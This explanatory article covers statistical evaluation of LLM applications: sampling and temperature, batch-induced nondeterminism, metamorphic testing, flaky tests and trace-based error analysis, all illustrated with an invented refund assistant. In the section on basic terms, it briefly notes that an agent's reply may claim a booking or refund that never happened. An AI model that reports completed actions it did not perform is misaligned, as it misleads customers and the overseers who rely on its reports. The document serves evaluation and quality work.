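# Statistical methods for making LLM applications more predictable: evals, error analysis and governance loops

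## What does it mean for an LLM application to be predictable?

An LLM application is a software product, such as a customer-service chatbot or coding assistant, built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text to continue any passage it receives. The application can give different answers to the same request, and nobody can list in advance every way an answer might be wrong. Teams that run LLM applications have therefore turned to methods from statistics and industrial quality control. They sample the product's behaviour, estimate how often it goes wrong, and act when the estimate falls outside the limits they have set.

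In this work, an LLM application is predictable when its team knows roughly how often its answers fail and under what conditions that knowledge holds. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since it doesn't require anyone to predict a particular answer.

### What the application contains and how it produces text

The model is only one part of the product. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the model, the tools and the instructions as the three core components of an agent, an application whose model controls the steps of a task. A tool is a function in ordinary code that the model can call, such as one that looks up an order. The application sends the instructions to the model in a text called the prompt. Many applications also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the prompt. A fault in any of these parts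 can reach the customer. For example, even an excellent model will give wrong answers if the policy document it receives is out of date.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text, averaging about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This draw is called sampling (Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

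Suppose the text so far is "Your refund will arrive in" and the next token has an 80% chance of being "five" and a 20% chance of being "seven". About one customer in five will read "seven", and the rest of the reply will build on that word. A setting called temperature changes these odds. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 raises odds of 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and a temperature of 2 lowers them to 2 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, although in practice the output of commercial services still varies. Some vendors have withdrawn the setting. The programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

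Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, writes the process as Y ~ p̂(· | x), meaning that for a request x, the output Y is drawn from a probability distribution the model has learned. Drawing Y this way doesn't include checking it against the facts or anyone's rules. The model can give "five" a probability of 80% because that word is likely to follow in text of this kind, even if the shop's bank takes nine days. Dobriban therefore attributes the lack of a built-in guarantee of correctness to how these models work, and looks to statistical methods outside the model for assurance.

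### A refund assistant

Consider an online shop whose refund assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week. (The shop and all its figures, here and later, are invented.) The application retrieves the shop's written refund policy and places it in the prompt. The policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery and requires human staff to handle any refund above $200. The assistant can look up orders, call a tool that issues refunds, and hand a conversation over to staff.

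An OpenAI guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because simple rules can't handle the exceptions and context involved. The guide also lists large refunds and order cancellations among the actions that should trigger human oversight until the team has grounds for confidence in the agent. Deciding what counts as grounds for confidence is a statistical problem.

### Determinism, correctness and statistical predictability

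People who call an LLM application unpredictable may mean that it lacks any of three properties. An application is deterministic if the same input always produces the identical output. An output is correct if it is acceptable for its purpose. For the refund assistant, this means that the output fits the policy and the facts of the order, which many different wordings can do. An application is statistically predictable if the team knows, within stated limits, how often it fails under stated conditions.

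The statistical sense comes from manufacturing. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931), who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked readers to write the letter *a* repeatedly and try to make every copy alike. Nobody can, yet each person's letters stay within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. Shewhart concluded that even a controlled quality varies, and called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us "predict, at least within limits" how it will vary. This means we can state, at least approximately, the probability that the next observation will fall within the limits. We can predict an eclipse far more precisely than the length of one person's life, but Shewhart thought the second case was more typical of science and industry. The refund assistant is also closer to the second case, since a team may know about how many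 conversations will go wrong on Tuesday without knowing which ones.

A single request shows how an application can have one of these properties without another. A customer asks for a refund 35 days after delivery, and the policy requires a refusal.

- Version A of the assistant approves the refund in exactly the same words every time. It is deterministic and wrong, and nobody has counted its errors on other requests.
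- Version B refuses in different words each time, and every refusal is acceptable. Its answers to this customer are correct, but the team has examined no others and cannot say what the next thousand customers will get.
- Version C also varies its wording, and on this occasion it approves the refund. The team has checked a random sample of late requests every week, however, and has found wrongful approvals in about 4% of them, within a stated margin. Its behaviour is statistically predictable, though neither deterministic nor, in this conversation, correct.

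Correctness, determinism and statistical predictability are properties of different things, so an application can have one without the others. Correctness is a property of one output, and determinism is a property of repeated runs on one input. Statistical predictability depends on a whole population of requests and what has been learned about it. A deterministic refund assistant would still have a failure rate, because customers write different messages. Dobriban makes the related point that setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't make it intrinsically correct.

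Experiments have also found that working agents can be consistent but wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 200 questions that require facts from several passages. Where a model followed at most two distinct sequences of actions across its ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% where it followed four or more. But on 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent behaved consistently and its most common answer was wrong. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because of their wording. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent "errors" were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", and the rest were real errors. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with 64 questions right in all ten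 runs and 23 wrong in all ten.

Variation can also be harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that call tools. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, but the arguments (the values they passed to those tools) varied much more. Runs with a stable order of tools succeeded more often (90.2% against 61.2%), while variation in the arguments had no detectable relation to success. The second finding may not reassure a refund team, because one of the arguments to its refund tool is the amount of money.

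*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that separates consistency from correctness. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its repeated attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The paper uses "predictability" for a different property, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. That would be valuable in a refund assistant, but a team can know an application's failure rate even if the application can't detect its own failures.

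They also point out that an average failure rate doesn't show which conversations fail. Imagine two assistants that each fail in 10% of conversations, one whenever a gift card is involved and the other at random. The first assistant's team can start sending gift card conversations to staff tomorrow. "Under stated conditions" belongs in the definition because a rate is more useful when the team knows which requests it describes.

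### The basic terms

All this work relies on traces. A trace is the full record of one session, including the messages, tool calls, retrieved material and final answer. Software vendors differ in what they count as one trace, so a team should check what its own tools store. The trace of a refund request would contain the customer's complaint, the order record, the policy passage in the prompt, the refund tool call and its result, and the reply.

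An eval is a repeatable test that checks one behaviour of the application on a set of examples and returns a result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial. A task may need several trials because outputs vary. The article also distinguishes what an agent reports from what has happened. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund assistant, an eval that checks only the reply would pass a conversation in which the assistant confirms a refund that the customer never receives.

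A failure mode is a named, recurring way in which the application goes wrong, such as "approves a refund after the 30-day window". The failure rate is the share of cases in a stated population in which it occurs. If 500 of the week's 10,000 conversations concern late refunds and the assistant wrongly approves 20 of them, the failure rate is 4% of late requests and 0.2% of all conversations. Both rates are correct, but neither is much use in a report that doesn't state the population.

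Few teams can read 10,000 traces a week, so they estimate error rates from a sample. Suppose the refund team reads a random sample of 200 conversations and finds at least one policy error in 12 of them. The observed rate is 6%, but another 200 would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. One common method gives a 95% interval here of about 3.5% to 10.2%, or roughly 350 to 1,020 of the week's conversations. If the team drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval applies only to that week's customers and that version of the assistant, because a new prompt or a holiday rush may change the rate.

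### Model benchmarks and product evals

The word "eval" covers two activities. *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, distinguishes model benchmarks from product evals. Model benchmarks compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, while product evals test whether a particular product does what its makers want. When developers release a model, they publish its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench, a set of complex command-line tasks.

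The guide gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Product evals for this agent might check whether it selected the correct order and whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond is little evidence of either, because the benchmark doesn't use the shop's systems. Product evals test everything the customer depends on, including prompts, retrieval, tools and ordinary code.

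A benchmark that resembles the product more closely is more useful, but its rules may still differ from the product's. *τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service, and its written retail policy lets an agent cancel an order only if its status is "pending" and the customer gives one of two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". A real shop might accept a third reason, or allow cancellation until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and then an agent with a perfect benchmark score would wrongly refuse some customers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Across the 15 models they tested, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A team building a refund agent could check for these errors first, but it would still need to measure how often they occur in its own application.

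Choosing the right check also requires a judgement about what the product is for. *XYEval* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to change small t-shirts in a pending order to purple, then said that cancelling the order would solve everything. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, cancelled the order and reported a refund of $2,772.44. This conversation would pass both of the cancellation checks above, because the agent cancelled the right order and the cancellation went through. *XYEval* counts it as a failure because the agent dropped the customer's original aim without asking whether a cancellation would serve it. Some shops would count it as a success because the customer asked for a cancellation and got one, and no public benchmark can settle the question for them.

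Benchmarks are still a sensible way to choose a model to start from, and a model that does badly on relevant ones is a poor candidate. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient for predicting performance in use, which is about right for a field where errors have serious consequences. It attributes the gap between benchmark results and performance in use to unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that a proxy outcome tracks the real one. A better-designed benchmark cannot test these assumptions. As *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes, most public benchmarks test models rather than deployed applications, so each organisation has to build its own suite from scratch.

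### The working cycle

Teams do this work in a cycle. People who know the refund policy read traces, write down what went wrong and group their notes into failure modes. The team then builds evals for the failure modes that matter and measures how often each occurs. An engineer changes something, perhaps the prompt, the policy document or the refund tool, and runs the evals again. The team releases the new version to customers only if it meets conditions they set beforehand. After the release, the team keeps sampling live conversations, because the customers, the model and the policy can all change. A named person decides how to respond to the results, which may mean making a repair, tightening the limit on what the assistant can refund, giving human staff more of the work, or changing nothing. The team then checks the next batch of traces to see whether the decision had its intended effect.

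## Why can an LLM application not be tested like ordinary software?

Programmers can already check a product more cheaply by writing tests than by reading samples of its traffic. A test is a short program that runs one part of the product on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, the refund shop's code might include a function that takes a delivery date and today's date and checks whether the order is still within the 30-day window. A test gives the function two dates 35 days apart and checks that it returns "no". The team reruns the test automatically after every code change, at almost no cost.

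Ordinary software testing works because three assumptions hold. Somebody knows the correct output before the test runs. The code gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so one run is enough. The specification is finite, so a few well-chosen inputs can represent the rest. For example, if a function only compares a number of days with 30, a programmer who has tested it at 30 and 31 has good reason to trust it at 33.

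None of the three holds for the refund assistant as a whole. The lack of repeatability is the easiest problem to notice and the one engineers can do most to fix.

### Sampling

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates sampling with an imaginary support agent that has just received a refund request. The model gives a raw score to each of four possible next steps: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. To turn a score z into a probability, the software computes exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, and divides by the total for all four steps. At a temperature of 1, the four values are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to roughly 19.13. The chance of a lookup is therefore 12.18/19.13, or about 64%.

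| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Sampling an unlikely token may change only a word in a chatbot's reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. The result of that action becomes part of the context for the agent's next step, so two runs that differ by one token can end with different outcomes for the customer.

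The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose sequence of numbers is determined by a starting number called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens again. But Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services that accept a seed promise only their best effort at repeating a result. A test also can't rely on temperature zero where a vendor has withdrawn the setting. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many vendors' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7.

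### Why the answer can change at temperature zero

The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models run in. The sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is about 1.0078 if the machine adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1 first. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

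A customer's reply can depend on the order of addition, and through it on how busy the server is:

1. The server gathers requests that arrive at about the same time and runs them through the model together, as a batch. This makes much better use of the graphics processor (GPU).
2. For every request, the model has to add up long lists of numbers. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can handle one whole sum. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum into pieces, share them among the cores and then add the partial results.
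3. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, and the total may differ in its last digits.
4. The difference carries through to the raw scores of the next token. Usually one token is far ahead and nothing visible happens. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, they can change places.
5. The new token joins the text, and the model continues from there.

The unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, which many engineers had blamed, does not fully explain why the same request can return different outputs. Thinking Machines showed this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting identical results every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests, or batch, will return the same outputs, but a customer controls only one request in the batch, and the number of others depends on traffic. The text of the other requests seems not to matter.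 In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), changing that text never affected the request under study, whereas changing the batch size often did.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines measured the effect on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

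The researchers then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant versions. These add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Making replies repeatable slowed the software down. On a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. Later engineering has reduced the slowdown, although the figures depend heavily on the set-up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a popular program for serving models, in tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested larger models spread over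 four GPUs and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took between 1.59 and 6.34 times as long per token as its normal mode.

Their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the server from switching between kernels as the batch changes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model that uses batch-invariant kernels throughout, which its developers say adds minimal overhead. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to accept numerical variation, at least for teams that run their own models.

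### How often rounding changes the text

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared five open models running in batches with a deterministic reference. It counted a flip whenever batching changed the token the model chose, and stopped counting after the first flip in each reply because the texts differ from then on. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, a 200-token reply would have about a 63% chance of containing a flip.

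When the same prompt produces different outputs, most of the differences are probably in wording, not substance. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server, the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

Flips are rare because most tokens have no close rival. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, recorded token probabilities for four models on four types of GPU, with 50 runs of each configuration. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but converting them to probabilities shrinks the variation when one token is far ahead. With two candidates, a small change d in the gap between their scores moves the leader's probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 50% and about 0.01d when p is 99%. The probabilities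 also shift at temperatures above zero, so a fixed seed can't guarantee the same reply if the batch changes them.

Rounding has more chances to change the output when an answer is long. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They found that runs can diverge where two possible next words are nearly tied. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration, but on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

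For one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps, the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In FP32 it was zero. The 9.15-point figure needs some caution because AIME has only 30 problems, each worth over three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Even so, a one-point difference between two prompts could come entirely from the hardware.

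Training can somewhat reduce the number of near-ties. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) added a penalty during training whenever the gap between the top two scores fell below a margin. They set the margin at twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts in the gap that batching caused. In a model of about half a billion parameters, flips fell by 35% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the share of replies that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on maths problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps as wide as before, so the method makes flips less frequent but does not rule them out. The experiments used only very small models, and the benefit did not carry over to other kinds of text.

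The measurements also show that a quick experiment can mislead anyone checking repeatability. One model showed no variation at any tested batch size with inputs of 512 tokens, but with inputs of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 disturbed more than half of the steps.

### Changes in context, tools and model version

Even with repeatable arithmetic, the refund assistant's answer depends on everything the application puts in the prompt. The answer can change when somebody edits the refund policy, when the retrieval software selects a different passage, or when the order system times out and the assistant has to reply without the delivery date. A customer who asks on day 30 and again on day 31 should get two different answers.

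Hydari and Iqbal separate these sources of variation from sampling because the two need different remedies. A seed controls how tokens are sampled but can't stop a database record from changing. To repeat a run, the team must save the full prompt and the result of every tool call, then replay them instead of contacting the live systems.

Replacing the model can break an application. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model returns an error if the calling code tries to force it to use a tool. If a shop relied on this to make its assistant look up every order, those requests would fail after the upgrade. A model's behaviour can also change without causing an error, which is harder to notice.

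### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

A test needs a way to decide whether the output is right, which software testers call an oracle. For the function that checks the refund window, the oracle is simple arithmetic. For a reply to an upset customer whose parcel arrived late and half empty, there is no single correct text to compare against, because many replies would be acceptable. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that human labellers may disagree about what is correct, and that paying them to label enough examples is often not feasible. The difficulty of finding an oracle is known as the oracle problem.

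The problem of testing a program without knowing the correct output is older than LLMs. In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs instead. For example, a tester may not know the square of a long number x, but knows that −x must have the same square. If the program gives different results for x and −x, it has a fault.

A metamorphic test for the refund assistant could use an order record with the message "I'd like a refund for the kettle," then the same record with the message "Could I please have my money back for the kettle?" The relation is that the assistant must make the same decision both times, whether that is to refund, refuse or hand over to staff. Ordinary code can check this by comparing the tool calls in the two traces.

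The assistant samples its replies, so a single mismatch between replies to the two wordings could be chance. The team should run each wording many times. If the assistant approved the refund in 2 of 50 runs with one wording and 19 of 50 with the other (invented figures), the wording would clearly matter.

Terragni's group collected 191 such relations for language tasks from the research literature and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of tests on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%.

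The researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the group's testing tool. It is hard to reword a message without changing its meaning. If the second customer had written "the kettle is no good", the assistant might reasonably have treated it as a complaint about a faulty product.

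Metamorphic testing finds inconsistent decisions with little effort, but it misses consistent mistakes. An assistant that wrongly approves both requests will pass, so the team still needs people who know the policy to find these mistakes.

### Flaky tests

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In ordinary software, the cause may be a slow network or two processes that finish in an unexpected order. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool, tried at Uber, that uses an LLM to repair flaky tests. Its developers allowed the model up to 18 attempts at each repair because it might fail once and succeed later with the same information. LLMs also recognise flaky tests inconsistently. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), repeated runs of the same classifier disagreed on up to 25% of the tests.

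The common practice of rerunning a flaky test and accepting a pass is dangerous for an LLM application because it discards failures that the team needs to count. Suppose the refund assistant wrongly approves a particular late request in 4% of attempts. A test that allows one retry will still pass 99.84% of the time. A mixture of passes and failures may accurately reflect how the product behaves, so the team should record the proportion.

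### What determinism would fix

Ordinary software also has flaky tests and oracle problems, and batch-invariant kernels can make an LLM deterministic. Determinism is useful for debugging. Suppose a trace shows that the assistant wrongly refunded $180. With a deterministic model and a saved copy of the prompt, seed and tool results, an engineer can reproduce the failure, remove one paragraph of the instructions and see whether the failure disappears. Without determinism, the failure might not return in 20 attempts even if the engineer had changed nothing.

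LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The engineer must also keep the hardware and software fixed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that major updates to the kernel library changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

Identical answers can still be wrong, as they were with Version A of the refund assistant. Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels to get 1,000 identical biographies, but this did not ensure that the facts in them were correct. Without those kernels, the biographies first differed where some said Queens and others said New York City, which was harmless because Queens is part of New York City.

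Making the model deterministic would not give it a finite specification. If the assistant refuses a late refund at 31 days and at 35, no line of code guarantees that it will refuse at 33, or at 35 when the customer mentions a stay in hospital. Each new wording is a new input, and Terragni describes LLMs as extraordinarily sensitive to phrasing. In *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a problem alongside randomness.

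A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines and correct them. The cause of an LLM's error may be spread across billions of parameters, and a prompt change that fixes one case doesn't guarantee that the next will work. Very large conventional systems can also surprise their programmers, so the difference is partly one of degree.

For these reasons, a single deterministic run of each test is a poor substitute for repeated measurement. If a team has the computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. Otherwise, they suggest a single run at temperature zero in FP32.

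### Ordinary tests that still work

Much of an LLM application is ordinary code, and ordinary tests work on it unchanged. The refund team can test whether the application calculates the 30-day window correctly, enforces permissions on customer records, and handles a timeout from the order system. The team can check that the refund tool doesn't pay twice if it receives the same request twice. It can also check that the application loads the current refund policy, and that the vendor's service still accepts the application's requests after a model upgrade.

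The team can test how the code handles bad model output without running the model. A test can replace the model with a stand-in that always calls the refund tool for $450. The policy sends any refund above $200 to human staff, so the tool should reject the call and the application should hand over the conversation. If the tool enforces the limit with a simple comparison, tests at $200 and $201 give the team good reason to trust it for every larger amount, whatever text the model produces.

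## How do teams find out how their application fails?

The refund team can write ordinary tests for its code because somebody has already decided what the code should do. Nobody has a list of the ways the assistant's conversations go wrong, so the team has to make one. The usual method is error analysis, the reading, grouping and counting of failures that starts the working cycle. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call this the most important activity in evals, because it helps a team decide which evals to write. (The two teach the course behind *AI Evals*.)

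The method comes from qualitative social research. *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), by the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, describes how to build theories from qualitative data. In this tradition, a code is a short label that a researcher attaches to a piece of text. Open coding means labeling whatever seems notable, without a prepared list, and axial coding means relating the labels to one another. Strauss and Juliet Corbin's version of axial coding covers the conditions and consequences around each phenomenon, but engineers use the term more loosely, for sorting notes into categories.

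### Reading traces and taking notes

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) advises starting with about 100 traces that cover different users and tasks. A coding agent can help choose them, but a person should read at least the first 30 without the agent's suggestions. Early suggestions can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would notice. The agent can then search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion.

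The figure of 100 traces has no theory behind it. Strick van Linschoten's notes on the course, *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), record Husain calling it a magic number to get people started. They also give the reading time for 100 traces as around an hour, or 36 seconds each. That pace is possible for short chats, but an agent's trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

For each trace, the reader writes a sentence or two about the first thing that went wrong. Suppose a customer with two orders asks for a refund on a kettle. The assistant opens the record for a toaster, sees that it arrived 40 days ago and refuses. The note should be "looked up the toaster instead of the kettle". If it were "wrongly refused a refund", an engineer would check the refund rules, which the assistant applied correctly to the wrong order.

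Some evidence suggests that the first fault is easy to overlook. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, which were annotated with the help of AI tools. Faults mostly entered early, often before the step that human labellers had called decisive. But recording only the first fault undercounts failures that tend to come late in a conversation, so Husain and Shankar suggest noting every independent failure when there is time.

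The notes describe what happened to the customer and leave the cause for later. *AI Evals* reports that people who put off diagnosis write better notes and get through more traces. It also recommends recording problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a reply that says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link because the application can't fetch one.

### Grouping and counting

Suppose the refund team reads 100 varied traces and finds something wrong in 20. One note says "allowed a return at 41 days because the customer had been ill", and another says "told the customer the window was 60 days". The team groups both under "refund promised outside policy". Strick van Linschoten recommends defining each failure mode so that a reader can answer yes or no to whether a trace shows it, which makes counting easier. The team ends up with three failure modes, shown here with invented counts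 and costs.

| Failure mode | Traces (of 100) | Average cost per case | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promised outside policy | 9 | $45 | $405 |
| Missed hand-over to staff | 6 | $30 | $180 |
| Wrong order selected | 5 | $110 | $550 |

The team should start with refunds outside policy if it ranks failures by frequency, or with wrong orders if it ranks them by cost, since the shop refunds an item the customer is happy with and then has to refund the right one too. Neither ranking is very secure, because another 100 traces could easily reorder counts this small, and an average cost can hide a rare, expensive failure. For example, a missed hand-over may usually take up a few minutes of staff time, but one of them could be a $2,000 refund that nobody checked.

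Some failures don't need an eval. For example, if the instructions never told the assistant to confirm which order the customer meant, the team should add that instruction and see whether the problem persists.

A well-known example of this work comes from Nurture Boss, a company that makes an AI assistant for the apartment-rental industry. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how its team built a simple viewer for conversations, with space for notes beside each one. The team put the notes in a spreadsheet, had an LLM propose a set of failure modes, assigned each conversation to these modes and counted the results with a pivot table. Three problems made up over 60% of the total: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling.

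The assistant failed 66% of the time when people said things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted these failures by type and wrote tests for them, and the success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain worked on the project, so this is a participant's account, and it has no comparison group. It still shows why he prefers to start from traces. A team that had started with standard metrics such as "hallucination" or "toxicity" would probably not have measured how well the assistant handled dates.

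### Which traces to read

The refund team chose its 100 traces for variety, so they include far more unusual cases than a random sample of 100 would. The 20 failures the team found therefore do not mean that 20% of customers had a bad conversation.

In random sampling, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is a fair estimate of the share across all conversations. However, most of the sampled conversations will be uneventful, and a small sample can miss rare failures. In clustered sampling, software groups conversations by similar content and takes a few from each group. Forty conversations about gift cards might get as much attention as 4,000 about delivery dates. This finds more kinds of failure in the same reading time, but the result depends on which features the software uses to form the groups.

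Targeted sampling selects traces that are likely to contain failures, using signals such as complaints, repeated tool calls or an automatic classifier. It finds examples quickly but favours problems the team already knows how to look for. Complaints are especially unreliable for a refund assistant, because a customer who gets a refund the policy doesn't allow has no reason to complain. Because targeted sampling can miss such failures, *AI Evals* recommends including some random traces in every batch.

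A targeted sample contains too many failures by design, so its raw failure rate is too high. The team can correct for this if it knows how likely each trace was to enter the sample. In an invented example, software flags 500 of the week's 10,000 conversations as suspicious. The team reads 50 random flagged traces and finds 15 failures, then reads 50 random unflagged traces and finds 2. The raw failure rate is 17%. But each flagged trace the team read represents 10 conversations (500/50), and each unflagged one represents 190 (9,500/50). The estimated number of failures is 15 × 10 + 2 × 190 = 530, or 5.3% of all conversations.

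The corrected figure is still uncertain because two unflagged traces account for 380 of the 530 estimated failures. If an agent had picked traces because they looked interesting, the team wouldn't know each trace's chance of being selected and couldn't correct the figure.

### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces and continuing until further traces neither reveal new failure modes nor change the definitions of existing ones. They call this point theoretical saturation, a term from Glaser and Strauss. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, the term originally meant the point at which further data no longer help to develop a category in the theory. Later researchers used it more broadly for any point at which new data add little.

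A team that stops there can still miss failure modes. If a failure mode occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that it never appears in n random traces is (1 − p)^n. If it occurs in 3% of conversations, the chance that it never appears in 100 random traces is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

| Share of conversations with the failure | Conversations per week (of 10,000) | Missed by 30 traces | Missed by 100 | Missed by 300 |
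|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 300 | 40% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 94% | 82% | 55% |

One hundred traces are therefore a reasonable start for finding common failures but a poor way to find rare ones. Even with common failures, if the assistant had ten different failure modes, each in 3% of conversations, there would be a nearly 40% chance of missing at least one of them. Going 20 traces in a row without seeing a new failure is even weaker evidence that none remain, since a failure with a 3% rate has a 54% chance of not appearing in those 20.

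van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating qualitative studies. The sample size needed for saturation depended more on how likely each code was to appear than on how many codes there were. Choosing sources that were sure to add something new was much more efficient than choosing at random. That supports the advice to read varied traces, although no real team can be sure beforehand which trace will add something.

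If a team has seen every failure mode many times, it has probably found most of what customers encounter, but if many have appeared only once, there are probably more. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula during their wartime codebreaking. If s failure modes have appeared exactly once in n random traces, the chance that the next trace shows an unseen one is about s/n.

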